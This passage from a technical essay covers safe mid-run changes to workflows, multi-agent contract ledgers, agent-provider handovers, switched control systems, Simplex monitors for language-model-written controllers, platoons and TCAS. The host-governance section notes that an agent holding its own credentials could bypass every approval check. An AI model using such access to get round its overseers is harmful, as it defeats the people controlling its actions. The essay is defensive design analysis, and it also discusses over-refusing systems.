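| goods sent, bill not sent | ready to send bill |
| bill sent, goods not sent | none |
| both sent | ready to record |
| recorded | recorded |

The order with only the bill sent has no matching state in the new process, where the bill never goes out before the goods. If the company treats the order as "ready to send goods", the customer gets the goods and a second bill. If the company treats it as "ready to record", the goods never go out. A clerk would send the goods without billing again, but a program that follows the new process has no step for that.

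This is the dynamic change bug. *Dynamic Change Within Workflow Systems* (Ellis, Keddara and Rozenberg, 1995) described it first. In the paper's version, an electronics company moves billing ahead of shipping. Orders already shipped but not yet billed go straight to the archive, so those customers never get a bill.

The company could stop accepting new orders and finish every current one before making the change, much like waiting for quiescence. Ellis and colleagues call this flushing the system. It is safe, but with thousands of orders it might take years. Most workflow software of the time instead let each case finish under the version it started with. Van der Aalst points out that this works badly for long cases such as mortgages, which last 20 to 30 years. If the process changed every month, a bank would have hundreds of versions running at once. A new law may also require existing cases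 to follow the new process from a certain date.

### Waiting until a case has left the change region

Van der Aalst's method moves each case separately, as soon as it is safe to do so. A case in state $M$ may move if the new process could have reached $M$ from its own starting state $i$, written

$$i \xrightarrow{\;*\;} M \quad \text{in the new process.}$$

The case can then finish properly, because every state that the new process can reach leads to a proper end.

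A large process can have millions of states, so van der Aalst compares the diagrams of the two processes instead of listing their states. His algorithm first marks every step and waiting point attached to a connection that appears in only one diagram. It then adds the branches that split or rejoin around the marked parts, and repeats this until nothing more needs adding. Finally, it drops the waiting points on the edge, and the parts that remain form the change region. A case inside the region continues under the old process and moves to the new one once it leaves the region. Van der Aalst proves that every case outside the region can move safely.

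He doesn't prove that every case inside the region is unsafe to move, and many are safe. In the shipping example, the region covers everything between preparing and recording the shipment, so it holds back orders in four of the six states, although only one of those four lacks a match. In another example, a company removes a quality check from its complaints process. The region covers everything between registering a complaint and archiving it, so every complaint in progress has to finish under the old process.

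Pradhan and Joshi (2020), in *A Structural Approach to Dynamic Migration in Petri Net Models of Structured Workflows*, give examples in which the computed region holds cases back even though all of them could move immediately. They also show that a perfect region, one that holds back only the unsafe cases, may not exist. There is none in the shipping example, where the unsafe order is at two points in the process, "goods not sent" and "bill sent". A region is a set of individual points, so it must include at least one of these to catch that order. But including "goods not sent" also holds back an order with nothing sent, and including "bill sent" also holds back an order with both sent, although both of these orders are safe to move. Checking combinations of points would solve the problem here, but the number of combinations grows quickly in larger processes.

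Ellis and colleagues suggest keeping the old and new versions of the changed part side by side within one process. Orders already in the old part finish there, while later orders enter the new part. They prove that this is correct when the new part allows less than the old one did, as in the shipping example. But the process becomes more complicated with each change unless someone removes the old parts.

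None of these tests checks whether a case has met the new requirements. Suppose the company adds a fraud check just before it sends the goods. An order whose goods have already gone out is past the change region, so it may move to the new process, where it will finish without the check. If the fraud check must also cover existing orders, someone must add that as a separate duty.

### When a model rewrites its own half-finished program

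A similar problem arises when a language model repairs a program that failed partway through. Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026), in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, describe a platform on which a model writes short programs that call paid services such as image generators. Suppose a program gets three images and fails on the fourth. When the model sees the error and rewrites the program, the new version pays for the first three images again. Some platforms avoid this by replaying the recorded results, but if the model has changed the description of the second image, the platform may return the old image without reporting an error.

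Jiang and colleagues identify each call by its place in the program, its parallel branch, and how many times it has already run there. Once a call has succeeded, its identity and contents are fixed, although the model can still change the code around it. Before a rewritten program runs, one check rejects it if it removes or alters a completed call. During the run, another check stops the program if a completed call comes up again with different contents. In tests on media programs, 22 repairs that passed the first check reused 258 completed calls without repeating any. A test with six parallel branches made seven paid calls instead of twelve.

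These checks also reject some harmless changes. In one repair, the model moved an image call into a separate function. The program would have done the same thing, but the check stopped it because the call had moved. Jiang and colleagues prove that no local way of identifying calls can recognise every moved call and also never reuse the wrong result. They chose to stop the program rather than risk paying twice.

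### Three companies and a closed road

A company can decide alone what to do with its stranded orders, but when several companies share the work, each has made promises to the others and relies on theirs. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer, a supplier and a carrier, each represented by its own agent. The buyer wants 100 units but will accept 80. The three agree on 90 units at a price of 10 each, with payment due after the buyer accepts the goods. Then a road closes, and the carrier can't deliver on time unless someone pays for faster transport.

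If the agents discuss a date change only in messages, the carrier may think the date has moved while the buyer still expects the original one. Wang and colleagues therefore have a program keep a shared ledger of the agreement and everything owed under it. The old version stays in force until a new version replaces it atomically, meaning either the whole change takes effect or none of it does.

The new version must deal with every outstanding obligation. The program takes the list of obligations from the ledger and ignores any shorter list in the proposal, because an agent trying to fix a delivery date can easily forget a payment that isn't due yet. For each obligation, the proposal must specify one of five dispositions and give grounds for it.

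| Disposition | What happens to the old obligation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| carry | it continues unchanged | the buyer still pays after acceptance |
| discharge | it ends because the debtor has achieved the result | the supplier has delivered the first batch |
| excuse | it ends under an exception in the agreement | a clause covers road closures |
| breach | the ledger records that the debtor broke it | the carrier was late with no excuse |
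| waive | someone with authority releases the debtor | the buyer forgives a late delivery |

An obligation can be carried over only if its substance stays the same. To change the quantity or the price, the parties have to end the old obligation on suitable grounds and create a new one. A later version of the software marks the old obligation as "superseded" and links it to its replacement, so that nobody mistakes it for a fulfilled one.

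Each affected company then confirms the exact text. The program computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the new terms and all the dispositions, and each confirmation applies only to that hash. If anyone changes a term, the hash changes and the companies have to confirm again. Silence doesn't count as consent, and neither does an agent's message that its company will probably agree.

Let $C^v$ be the current version, $C^{v+1}$ the proposed one, $K$ the set of outstanding obligations in the ledger, and $\mu$ the list that gives each a disposition. Let $R$ be the set of confirmations that the change requires and $h$ the hash. Slightly simplified, the new version may take effect at time $t$ only if

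$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{Current}(C^v) \ \wedge\ \text{SuccessorOf}(C^{v+1}, C^v) \ \wedge\ \text{Valid}(C^{v+1}, t)\\
&\wedge\ \text{Complete}(\mu, K) \ \wedge\ \forall r \in R:\ \text{Confirmed}\big(r,\, h(C^{v+1}, \mu),\, t\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The version being replaced, $C^v$, must still be current, so that two amendments can't both replace it. The proposal must be the direct successor of $C^v$, and its terms must pass the checks on authority and fixed limits such as budgets. Every outstanding obligation must have a permitted disposition, and every required confirmation must apply to the proposal's exact text.

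Wang and colleagues argue that no obligation can then drop out of the ledger without a recorded reason. This assumes that the confirmations and reported facts are genuine, that the ledger starts out complete, and that changes happen one at a time. Keeping several copies of the ledger consistent is left to methods like those in the earlier sections. The companies' own systems also have to check the ledger before they act, because a warehouse working from last week's printout can still ship under the old terms.

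The commit condition doesn't guarantee that the parties will ever agree on a new version, and the old deadlines apply until they do. To prepare for this, the parties can write options into the original agreement that don't require a new version, such as a two-day extension after a confirmed transport disruption. They can also agree in advance on penalties for withdrawal, which a later section covers.

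### Testing the checks

Wang and colleagues tested five sets of checks in a simulated business world. The agents ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model by the standards of late 2026, with extended reasoning switched off. For each set, they prepared 50 ordinary cases and 50 challenge cases that each contained a trap, such as a proposal that omits an obligation. The agents attempted every case twice, once with all the checks and once with some removed, and had up to 37 rounds each time. An outcome counted as correct only if the final ledger showed the right result for every obligation. The table gives the number of correct outcomes out of 50.

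| What the researchers removed | Challenge cases, all checks | Challenge cases, some removed | Ordinary cases, all checks | Ordinary cases, some removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taking the list of obligations from the ledger | 37 | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| including obligations whose condition is not yet met | 1 | 10 | 29 | 21 |
| changing old and new obligations in one step | 0 | 0 | 31 | 35 |
| requiring every affected party to sign before closing | 31 | 37 | 30 | 30 |
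| ledger list, single step and signatures, plus checks on where evidence came from | 30 | 41 | 31 | 35 |

Taking the list from the ledger more than doubled the number of correct outcomes in the challenge cases. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.00025$, corrected for five comparisons). In 24 cases, the agents succeeded only with the check. Without it, they failed at the final checks in 7 of these and went wrong earlier in the other 17, by getting stuck in loops or stopping too soon. The check therefore did more than block bad amendments, and its feedback may also have helped the agents. A follow-up audit found no difference, with 9 of 10 challenge cases correct either way, but its sample was very small.

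Including conditional obligations appeared to worsen results in the challenge cases, with 1 correct outcome compared with 10 when they were left out. This is a concern because agents forget these obligations most easily. Wang and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. The records omit the details of the agents' actions, so it is unclear whether the check blocked legitimate progress or whether agents without it took unsafe shortcuts that happened to end well.

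In the follow-up audit, all 40 attempts at cases of this kind failed, both with and without the check. The agents first asked for a confirmation that named the buyer in connection with a new freight fee, but most of their proposals listed the fee as owed to the carrier. The program rejected the mismatched confirmation, and the agents couldn't get a corrected one because the simulated company issued each confirmation only once. This explains why the audited attempts failed, but not why removing the check helped in the main experiment.

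The challenge cases for the single-step check produced no correct outcomes, so they can't show whether the check helps. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

In an earlier experiment, the agents struggled to write an acceptable amendment. They submitted 62 renegotiations across 60 cases, and the program accepted one. It rejected 45 because they used invalid dispositions and 16 because the list of dispositions was malformed. A typical proposal gave "postponement" as the disposition, which is a natural word after a road closure but isn't one of the five permitted values. The instructions gave the agents little guidance about these values.

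Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of the whole system on 477 cases. The two versions got 53 and 54 correct. Across all 954 attempts, the agents tried to amend an agreement only once, without success. Only 96 attempts produced a first agreement that took effect, mainly because confirmations were missing, so the rest had nothing to amend.

All these experiments used simulated companies, cases the researchers generated themselves, and approvals with no human delay. The researchers also discarded 400 early attempts because the agents lacked a necessary tool, then reused the same business cases in the final experiment. A stronger model might do much better, especially at filling in the proposals correctly.

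### When refusing a change does harm

The checks kept the ledger safe in the audit, where the program rejected 818 actions and none of them altered the agreement. But a system that accepts almost no amendments has few chances to lose an obligation through one. After an amendment is rejected, the road is still closed, the carrier is still bound to a date it can't meet, and the buyer is still waiting for the goods. The companies may then reach a deal by phone and ignore the ledger, which brings back the confusion it was meant to prevent. Van der Aalst similarly warned that rigid workflow software becomes a liability if people often have to work around it.

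Much of the progress lost in these experiments was lost without any gain in safety. The 45 invalid dispositions were mistakes in filling out a form, and the program could have prevented many of them by listing the outstanding obligations and offering five choices for each. Issuing each confirmation only once was also unnecessary, because under the design a company should normally remain free to confirm a corrected text after a rejection.

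Wang and colleagues later added a tool that turns an agent's choices into a correctly formed proposal and reports what is missing. With this tool, three agents running on Qwen3.6-27B completed a deal. They first agreed on 75 units for 47,000 yuan. After the first 20 units had arrived and passed inspection, the supplier's capacity fell and the original route closed. The agents agreed on a new route and an extra 1,500 yuan for freight, and the buyer waived the lateness of the first batch. The new version credited the 20 units already delivered, so the supplier owed 55 more. The goods arrived, and the payments matched the new terms.

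This run shows that the process can work, but not how often, because it was a single success on a case the researchers knew, and they stopped development after seeing it succeed. The run also exposed a gap in the checks. The first agreement took effect at time 64 with a delivery deadline of 65, although transport took two units of time. The program accepted this impossible deadline because it had checked only that the deadline was in the future.

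### Replacing the agent that was doing the work

Obligations also have to survive when an organisation replaces the agent handling them. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes a Host Governance Contract for this purpose. The contract separates the host (the organisation's own system for granting permission, carrying out actions and keeping records) from the runtime (the agent that plans the work). The organisation can then switch to another provider's runtime while keeping the same host.

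The two providers' agents may understand "approved" differently. Majid notes that in one coding tool, DeepSeek Harness, an approval covers a single tool call, while OpenAI's Codex also allows approvals that cover a whole category of commands for a session. If a new agent interprets an old approval more broadly, the organisation's rules have changed without anyone deciding to change them.

Under the Host Governance Contract, a decision to allow an action covers only that exact action. If a manager approves a purchase order and the agent then changes the delivery address, the host treats the changed order as a new action that needs a new approval. An approval also can't give the agent's user authority the user didn't already have.

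Before the host sends an approved order, it permanently records that it has used its one permission to do so. In Majid's example, the connection then fails before a reply arrives. The supplier may or may not have the order, so the host records the outcome as unknown and doesn't resend the order. It also holds any other action that might duplicate or depend on the order. By default, the hold covers every action under the host's control in the same piece of work.

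The organisation now switches providers. The host first prevents the old agent from sending anything more. The new agent then proposes an order for the same purchase under a new identifier. A simple check for repeated identifiers would let this order through, and the organisation might buy the same goods twice, but the hold stops it. The host then finds the first order in the purchasing system and marks the second as unnecessary.

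Majid lists six conditions that a change of provider must meet:

- Operations keep the same meaning.
- Nobody's authority expands, and no new recipient gets access to protected data without permission.
- The host can still identify approved actions, and it can't reuse a permission to send.
- Each decision keeps its record of who or what made it, under which policy, and for how long it is valid.
- An unknown outcome stays unknown until there is evidence.
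- Unfinished work and holds carry over, and the old agent stays locked out.

These protections depend on every relevant action going through the host. An agent with its own password for the purchasing system could bypass all of them. The host must also keep records that survive crashes and that nobody can alter secretly or replace with an older copy.

Even then, the host guarantees only that it sends each order at most once. The supplier's system might process one message twice. The host might also crash after using its permission but before sending the order, in which case the order never goes out unless someone authorises a new one. Two unrelated pieces of work could still order the same goods.

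Majid hasn't yet built or measured the system. He proposes 13 tests for anyone who does. They cover completing authorised work as well as blocking unsafe work, because an agent that refused everything could pass many of the safety tests. A hold can also delay work unrelated to the uncertain order. An authorised person may let specific work go ahead, but the host must record who allowed it and on what evidence, and it still treats the first order's outcome as unknown.

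## Switching control modes in moving machines

A drone in flight keeps moving while its control program changes, so nobody can pause it the way they can hold an uncertain purchase order while someone finds out what happened to the order.

Machines like drones usually have several modes, each with its own control law, a rule that turns measurements into commands for the motors or brakes. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, describes hybrid systems as those that combine logical and continuous processes. A warehouse robot is one example. Its position and speed change smoothly, while its mode jumps from "driving" to "docking". If $x$ lists the continuous quantities and $\sigma(t)$ is the mode at time $t$, then

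$$\dot{x} = f_{\sigma(t)}(x).$$

A mode is stable if it keeps the machine close to a target state after a small disturbance and eventually brings it back there. Engineers normally test each mode for this property, but a machine that switches between stable modes can still be unstable.

### Two stable modes that fail together

Suppose a controller has to bring two errors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to zero. It has two modes, $\dot{x} = Ax$ and $\dot{x} = Bx$, with

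$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ -100 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each mode alone makes the state spiral in to zero. Mode A's spiral is tall and narrow, and mode B's is short and wide. In this example, the machine uses mode A when the errors have opposite signs (quadrants two and four) and mode B when they have the same sign (quadrants one and three). The table shows the state $(x_1, x_2)$ through one full turn.

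| Time | Mode A only | Mode B only | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.05 s | (0, −3.0) | (0, −0.30) | (0, −3.0) |
| 0.10 s | (−0.91, 0) | (−0.91, 0) | (−9.1, 0) |
| 0.15 s | (0, 2.7) | (0, 0.27) | (0, 27) |
| 0.20 s | (0.82, 0) | (0.82, 0) | (82, 0) |

Mode A carries the state out to a distance of 3 and would then bring it back to 0.91. But at the far point the machine switches to mode B, which stretches the path in the other direction. Every quarter turn multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{10}\,e^{-0.05} \approx 3.0$. If the machine used the modes in the opposite quadrants, the distance would shrink to less than 1 percent of its starting value in one turn.

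This machine's stability therefore depends on when it switches. Testing many repeating patterns of switches doesn't prove that a system is stable under all switching either. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a four-mode system that is stable under every repeating pattern but not under arbitrary switching.

### How long to stay in a mode

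Control engineers analyse stability with an energy function, also called a Lyapunov function. This is a number $V$ that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it doesn't have to be physical energy. Each mode $p$ has its own function $V_p$, which falls while that mode is running. At a switch, the engineer starts measuring with the new mode's function, which may give a larger number for the same state. Suppose that

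$$\dot{V}_p \le -r V_p \quad\text{in mode } p, \qquad V_q \le m V_p \quad\text{for any two modes } p \text{ and } q.$$

If the machine stays in a mode for time $T$ and then switches, the energy ends up at no more than $m e^{-rT}$ times its earlier value. This factor is below 1 when

$$T > \frac{\ln m}{r}.$$

With $m = 4$ and $r = 0.5$ per second, the machine has to stay in each mode for more than 2.8 seconds, a minimum called the dwell time.

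The two spiralling modes have energy functions $V_A = 10x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $V_B = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$, so $r = 2$ and $m = 10$. The dwell time is therefore 1.15 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds between switches in the unstable pattern. The condition is nearly exact here, since switching every 1.14 seconds at the worst points makes the state grow by almost 1 percent each time. In other systems, the condition can require much longer waits than necessary, because it assumes the worst increase at every switch.

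If one energy function works for every mode, then $m = 1$ and the machine may switch at any time. Otherwise, the engineer has to compare the modes in pairs. Tan, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic*, note that the number of conditions grows with the square of the number of modes, which makes proofs by hand error-prone. They used a theorem prover to check the proofs. In one of their examples, a cruise controller, a numerical search suggested energy functions that had to be corrected before they were sound.

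Branicky's condition is based on energy rather than time. Whenever the machine returns to a mode, that mode's energy must be lower than when the machine last left it. If this holds, a machine that starts close enough to its target stays close to it. In the unstable pattern, $V_A$ is about 9 when the machine leaves mode A and about 820 when it returns a quarter turn later. A supervisor program that stored the first value could block the switch back to A.

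### Slow on average

A machine may occasionally need to switch twice in quick succession. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, allow this if the switches are rare enough overall. The number of switches $N$ between times $t_0$ and $t$ must satisfy

$$N(t, t_0) \le N_0 + \frac{t - t_0}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$, the chatter bound, allows for short bursts. Each switch multiplies the energy by at most $m$, so

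$$V(t) \le m^{N_0}\, e^{-(r - \ln m/\tau)(t - t_0)}\, V(t_0).$$

The energy still decays in the long run if $\tau > \ln m / r$, the same threshold as before, but it can rise first. With $m = 4$ and $N_0 = 3$, a burst of switches could multiply it by up to 64.

Hespanha and Morse apply this to a supervisor that chooses among several controllers because nobody knows exactly how the machine behaves. The supervisor keeps an error score for each model of the machine and switches only when another model's score is lower by a set margin. It needs no fixed dwell time, and with suitable settings it switches slowly on average even when measurements are noisy. A fixed dwell time can be harmful because, if the supervisor has picked an unsuitable controller for a nonlinear machine, the machine's state may grow without bound before the wait is over.

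### Several machines switching at once

These conditions apply to all the switches in the system combined, so they become harder to meet when several agents are physically connected. Suppose three robots carry a large panel together, and $m = 4$ and $r = 0.5$ describe the whole arrangement. Each robot waits at least 4 seconds between its own switches, which is more than the required 2.8. Together they can still switch every 1.3 seconds on average, so the proof no longer guarantees stability, although the panel may still be stable.

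The group can't rely on a fixed dwell time, because two robots might switch a few milliseconds apart. It can use an average dwell time, with a chatter bound of 3, if each robot waits more than $3 \times 2.77 \approx 8.3$ seconds between its own switches. With $n$ robots, each must wait more than $n \ln m / r$. Alternatively, the robots could pass around a permit to switch, which would space out the group's switches but make some robots wait.

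The calculation also assumes that every combination of modes is stable. *Compositional Construction of Barrier Functions for Switched Impulsive Systems* (Bieker, Kussaba and colleagues, 2024) shows how two connected subsystems that switch at different times can be treated as one system with three modes. The middle mode is a mixed state, in which only one subsystem has switched. Three robots with two modes each have six mixed combinations. If any of these is unstable, waiting longer in it makes matters worse.

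When agents join or leave, the number of quantities needed to describe the group changes, so the states before and after can't be compared directly. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Dimension-Varying Control Systems*, compare lists of different lengths by repeating their entries until the lengths match. For example, (1, 3) becomes (1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 3) becomes (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). They used the resulting distance to measure the jumps when one of three generators leaves a power system and later reconnects. Their dwell-time check covers a finite schedule of events, but agent crashes are unscheduled.

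### Staying inside a safe set

A stable machine can still hit an obstacle. Ravanbakhsh (2018), in *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design*, defines safety as staying inside a safe set at all times, and stability as staying near a target state and approaching it. Mode A in the earlier example is stable, but it carries the state from a distance of 1 to a distance of 3 before bringing it back, so the machine would hit a wall at a distance of 2. Conversely, a drone that circles forever inside its permitted area is safe but never settles at a target.

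A minimum dwell time can conflict with safety. One of Ravanbakhsh's examples amounts to a robot driving into a wedge between two walls and turning away each time it reaches one. Each crossing takes a third as long as the one before, so the robot would have to switch infinitely often within a second, which engineers call Zeno behaviour. A dwell time prevents this, but the robot then hits a wall before it is allowed to turn.

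Engineers can prove that a machine stays safe with a barrier function $B$, which is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. In the version that Bieker and colleagues use, it must also satisfy

$$\dot{B} \le \lambda B \quad\text{in every mode}, \qquad B(x^{+}) \le \theta B(x^{-}) \quad\text{at every jump},$$

for some number $\lambda$ and some $\theta \ge 0$. Here $x^{-}$ is the state just before a jump and $x^{+}$ the state just after. On the boundary, where $B = 0$, the first condition stops $B$ from rising, so the machine can't cross into the unsafe region. The second covers sudden changes in the state itself, such as a loss of speed when a robot picks up a heavy box. Changing only the control law leaves position and speed as they were, so it needs no extra condition if the same $B$ works in both modes.

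Often each mode has its own barrier function. Consider a robot driving towards a wall at speed $v$, with distance $d$ left. If mode $p$ can brake at $a_p$, a suitable function is

$$B_p = \frac{v^2}{2a_p} - d,$$

the stopping distance minus the distance available. At 2 metres per second and 1 metre from the wall, a mode that brakes at 4 m/s² needs only half a metre. A gentler mode for carrying glass brakes at 1 m/s² and needs 2 metres. The robot is safe in the first mode but would hit the wall if it switched to the gentle mode now.

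Therefore, $B_q$ must already be at most zero before a machine switches from $p$ to $q$. The robot can brake hard for about 0.2 seconds, until it is moving at 1.15 metres per second with 0.67 metres left, and then switch. The controllers described in the section on finding a safe moment could plan this step automatically.

A single barrier function for a large group is difficult to compute. Bieker and colleagues construct one function for each subsystem and combine them by taking either their weighted sum or the largest after scaling. Each function has to account for the influence of neighbouring subsystems. Stricter conditions on the functions let designers compute them separately and in parallel. The researchers tried the method on a model of an epidemic, so it has yet to be shown useful for teams of robots.

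### Handing over without a jolt

A switch that satisfies all these conditions can still jerk the machine if the new controller lacks the old one's memory. Many controllers add up past errors to correct for steady forces. A drone hovering in a constant wind, for example, needs a constant tilt even when its position error is zero. A common control law is

$$u = k_P e + k_I I,$$

where $u$ is the command, $e$ the current error and $I$ the accumulated error. Suppose $e = 0$, $k_I = 2$ and $I = 5$, which gives a tilt of 10 degrees. If the new controller starts with $I = 0$, the drone levels out and the wind pushes it away. If it copies $I = 5$ but has $k_I' = 4$, the drone lurches to 20 degrees. To keep the same command, the new controller should start with

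$$I' = \frac{u - k_P' e}{k_I'} = 2.5.$$

Copying the stored number is safe only if both controllers use it the same way. A team of agents that inherits notes containing the word "done" has a similar problem, because the word may have meant something different when the notes were written.

If a controller moves, its memory has to move too. *The Importance, Design and Implementation of a Middleware for Networked Control Systems* (Kim and Kumar, 2009) describes Etherware, software that can replace a controller or move it to another computer while the system runs. Etherware carries over the controller's execution state, because stopping and restarting the program would disrupt control. Kim and Kumar demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it.

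*LITHE* (Lim and Clites, 2026) lets a language model write new control laws for a running robot. The robot's control loop runs 1,000 times a second on one core of a $250 Raspberry Pi computer. Another core loads the new program into memory, and the control loop switches to it in a single instruction at the end of a cycle. Accumulated errors and filtered speeds stay in shared memory outside both programs, so they survive the switch. In five-minute stress tests, sending the commands took at most 98.3 microseconds of each 1,000-microsecond cycle. A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, also rewrote the controller of a one-jointed arm to improve its accuracy without interrupting the loop.

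These tests concern timing, but a control law that arrives on time and starts with the right memory can still be unstable. A machine that accepts new laws from a language model therefore needs some protection against bad ones.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for machines whose newest controller might be faulty. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, with a simpler, thoroughly checked controller as backup. A monitor selects which one is in control.

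The monitor works with a recoverable set $R$, the states from which the trusted controller can still keep the machine safe. Handing over at the edge of $R$ may be too late, because the machine keeps moving between checks. Let $\text{Reach}(x, \Delta)$ be all the states that the advanced controller could bring about before the next check, $\Delta$ seconds from now. The advanced controller may stay in charge only if

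$$\text{Reach}(x, \Delta) \subseteq R.$$

The robot in the earlier example is driving towards the wall at 2 metres per second. The trusted controller brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs half a metre to stop the robot. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and between checks a faulty controller could accelerate the robot at up to 2 m/s². The robot could therefore cover 0.21 metres before the next check, reach 2.2 metres per second, and need another 0.61 metres to stop. The monitor must take over if less than 0.82 metres is left.

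This protection requires limits on what the motors can do, but no proof about the advanced controller. That makes it attractive for control laws written by a language model, which may be new every time. It also requires the monitor, the trusted controller and the recoverable set to be correct. For example, if the robot can brake at only 2 m/s² because the floor is wet, the monitor will take over too late.

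The monitor also has to limit how often it returns control to the advanced controller, because frequent switching could cause the instability described earlier. It can't delay a rescue, so it has to wait before returning control instead. If it waits at least $\tau$ seconds before each return, the machine can still switch twice in that time, once each way. $\tau$ must therefore be more than twice the ordinary dwell time, which is 5.5 seconds with $m = 4$ and $r = 0.5$.

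### Platoons that lose radio contact

Vehicles in a platoon drive close together by sharing information over the radio. Under cooperative adaptive cruise control, each vehicle receives data such as the acceleration of the vehicle ahead and also measures the gap with its own sensors. Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses only the sensors.

A platoon should be string stable, which means that a disturbance shrinks as it passes from one vehicle to the next. If every vehicle braked 5 percent harder than the one ahead, the 25th follower would brake more than three times as hard as the leader. Vehicles avoid this by keeping a large enough time gap, which is roughly the time a vehicle takes to reach the current position of the one ahead.

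*Graceful degradation of CACC performance subject to unreliable wireless communication* (2013) points out that a vehicle that loses radio messages would in effect fall back to ordinary cruise control, which needs a longer gap for string stability. It proposes an intermediate fallback that partly preserves string stability by using the vehicle's own sensors to estimate the acceleration of the one ahead.

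A simplified model shows why the estimate helps. Let $h$ be the time gap, $e$ the error in the gap, $u$ the vehicle's acceleration, and $a$ the acceleration of the vehicle ahead. Suppose the vehicle responds instantly and follows the law

$$h\dot{u} + u = k e + k_d \dot{e} + c\,a,$$

where $c$ is the fraction of $a$ that the controller knows about. If the damping is strong enough ($k_d^2 \ge 2k$), disturbances don't grow along the string as long as

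$$h \ge \sqrt{\frac{2(1 - c)}{k}}.$$

With $k = 0.2$ per second squared, the gaps at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) would be:

| What the controller knows about the acceleration ahead | Smallest time gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| nothing ($c = 0$) | 3.2 s | 79 m |
| an estimate that captures 85 percent | 1.2 s | 31 m |
| everything, with no delay ($c = 1$) | 0 s | 0 m |

Real vehicles need some gap even with perfect radio, because their engines and brakes take time to respond. The gap they need also depends on the control law. Some ordinary cruise controllers are string stable with a gap of 1.2 seconds and no radio.

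Radio contact can also be poor without failing completely. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) simulated strings of 5 to 25 vehicles that lost up to 60 percent of their messages at random. A longer time gap between vehicles improved string stability but reduced the number of vehicles the road could carry. Keeping a constant time gap worked better in long strings than keeping a constant distance.

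### When one car's fallback endangers another

A car that loses radio contact can't lengthen its gap instantly. Suppose a platoon travels at 25 metres per second with a time gap of 0.5 seconds, or 12.5 metres, and the fallback mode requires 1.2 seconds. The car then has to drop back another 17.5 metres. If it drives 1 metre per second slower than the car ahead, that takes 17.5 seconds, and until then it is closer than the fallback allows. The platoon's normal gap must therefore be long enough for the car to avoid a crash if the radio fails and the car ahead brakes at the same moment. Gaps that meet this condition correspond to the recoverable set in the Simplex architecture.

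Braking hard would open the gap sooner, but could cause a crash behind. If the car stops at 6 m/s², it needs 52 metres. The next car might react 0.2 seconds later and brake at only 5 m/s², so it needs 67.5 metres. The difference of more than 15 metres is greater than the 12.5-metre gap, and the cars collide. In general, for two cars travelling at speed $v$, the one behind can stop in time if

$$\text{gap} \ge v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_{\text{behind}}} - \frac{1}{a_{\text{ahead}}}\right),$$

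where $\delta$ is its reaction time and $a_{\text{behind}} \le a_{\text{ahead}}$ are the two braking rates. If the front car limits its braking to 5 m/s², a gap of 5 metres is enough. It has to know its neighbour's limit in advance, because it can't ask once the radio has failed. Vehicles could exchange these limits when they join the platoon.

A fallback that is harmless for one car can also cause trouble when every car uses it. If all nine followers in a ten-car platoon lose contact together and each drives 1 metre per second slower than the car ahead, the last one slows to 16 metres per second, and faster traffic may come up behind it. If each car drops back at 0.2 metres per second instead, the last car slows by only 1.8 metres per second, but the cars take almost 90 seconds to open their gaps. The cars have to choose between these risks while they can still communicate, so their agreement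 should specify the fallback before they close up.

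## Reversing an agreed manoeuvre in aircraft collision avoidance

Cars in a platoon can agree on a fallback before they close the gaps between them, but two airliners that meet unexpectedly have less than a minute to agree which will climb and which will descend. If one crew then does the opposite of what was agreed, the aircraft may have to swap directions with only seconds left.

Airliners make these agreements through the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers on the ground. Each aircraft's TCAS unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft to track their distance and altitude. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft meet. When about 25 to 30 seconds remain, the unit issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", which the pilot is supposed to obey.

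### Choosing opposite directions

A booklet on TCAS by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes how two units coordinate. A unit that has chosen "climb" for its own crew sends a message restricting the other unit to downward advisories. Before choosing, each unit checks whether it has received such a message and, if so, normally picks the direction opposite to the other unit's. The units usually detect the danger at slightly different times, so the choice made by the first to detect it sets the direction for both. Messages can get lost, as in the generals' problem, so each unit repeats its message every second while the advisory lasts.

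If both units detect the danger at the same moment, they may both choose "climb". The unit whose transponder has the higher address, a number that identifies the aircraft, then reverses its choice.

### When the agreed directions stop working

Suppose TCAS tells the crew of aircraft A to descend and the crew of aircraft B to climb. A's crew obeys, but B's crew follows a controller's instruction to descend. Both aircraft are now descending. The remedy is to reverse both advisories. A then climbs and B continues to descend, so the new agreement matches what B's crew is already doing.

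Older TCAS units could reverse an advisory only if the other aircraft had no TCAS. As Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, explains, the designers had assumed that pilots would follow their advisories, and this turned out to be false. Version 7, which US airlines began installing in late 1999, allowed two TCAS units to reverse together under three rules:

- A unit keeps its direction as long as it calculates that this will prevent a collision. The calculation assumes that its own crew will obey, but not that the other crew will.
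- Once the units have agreed on directions, only the one with the lower address can start a reversal. The other then reverses too.
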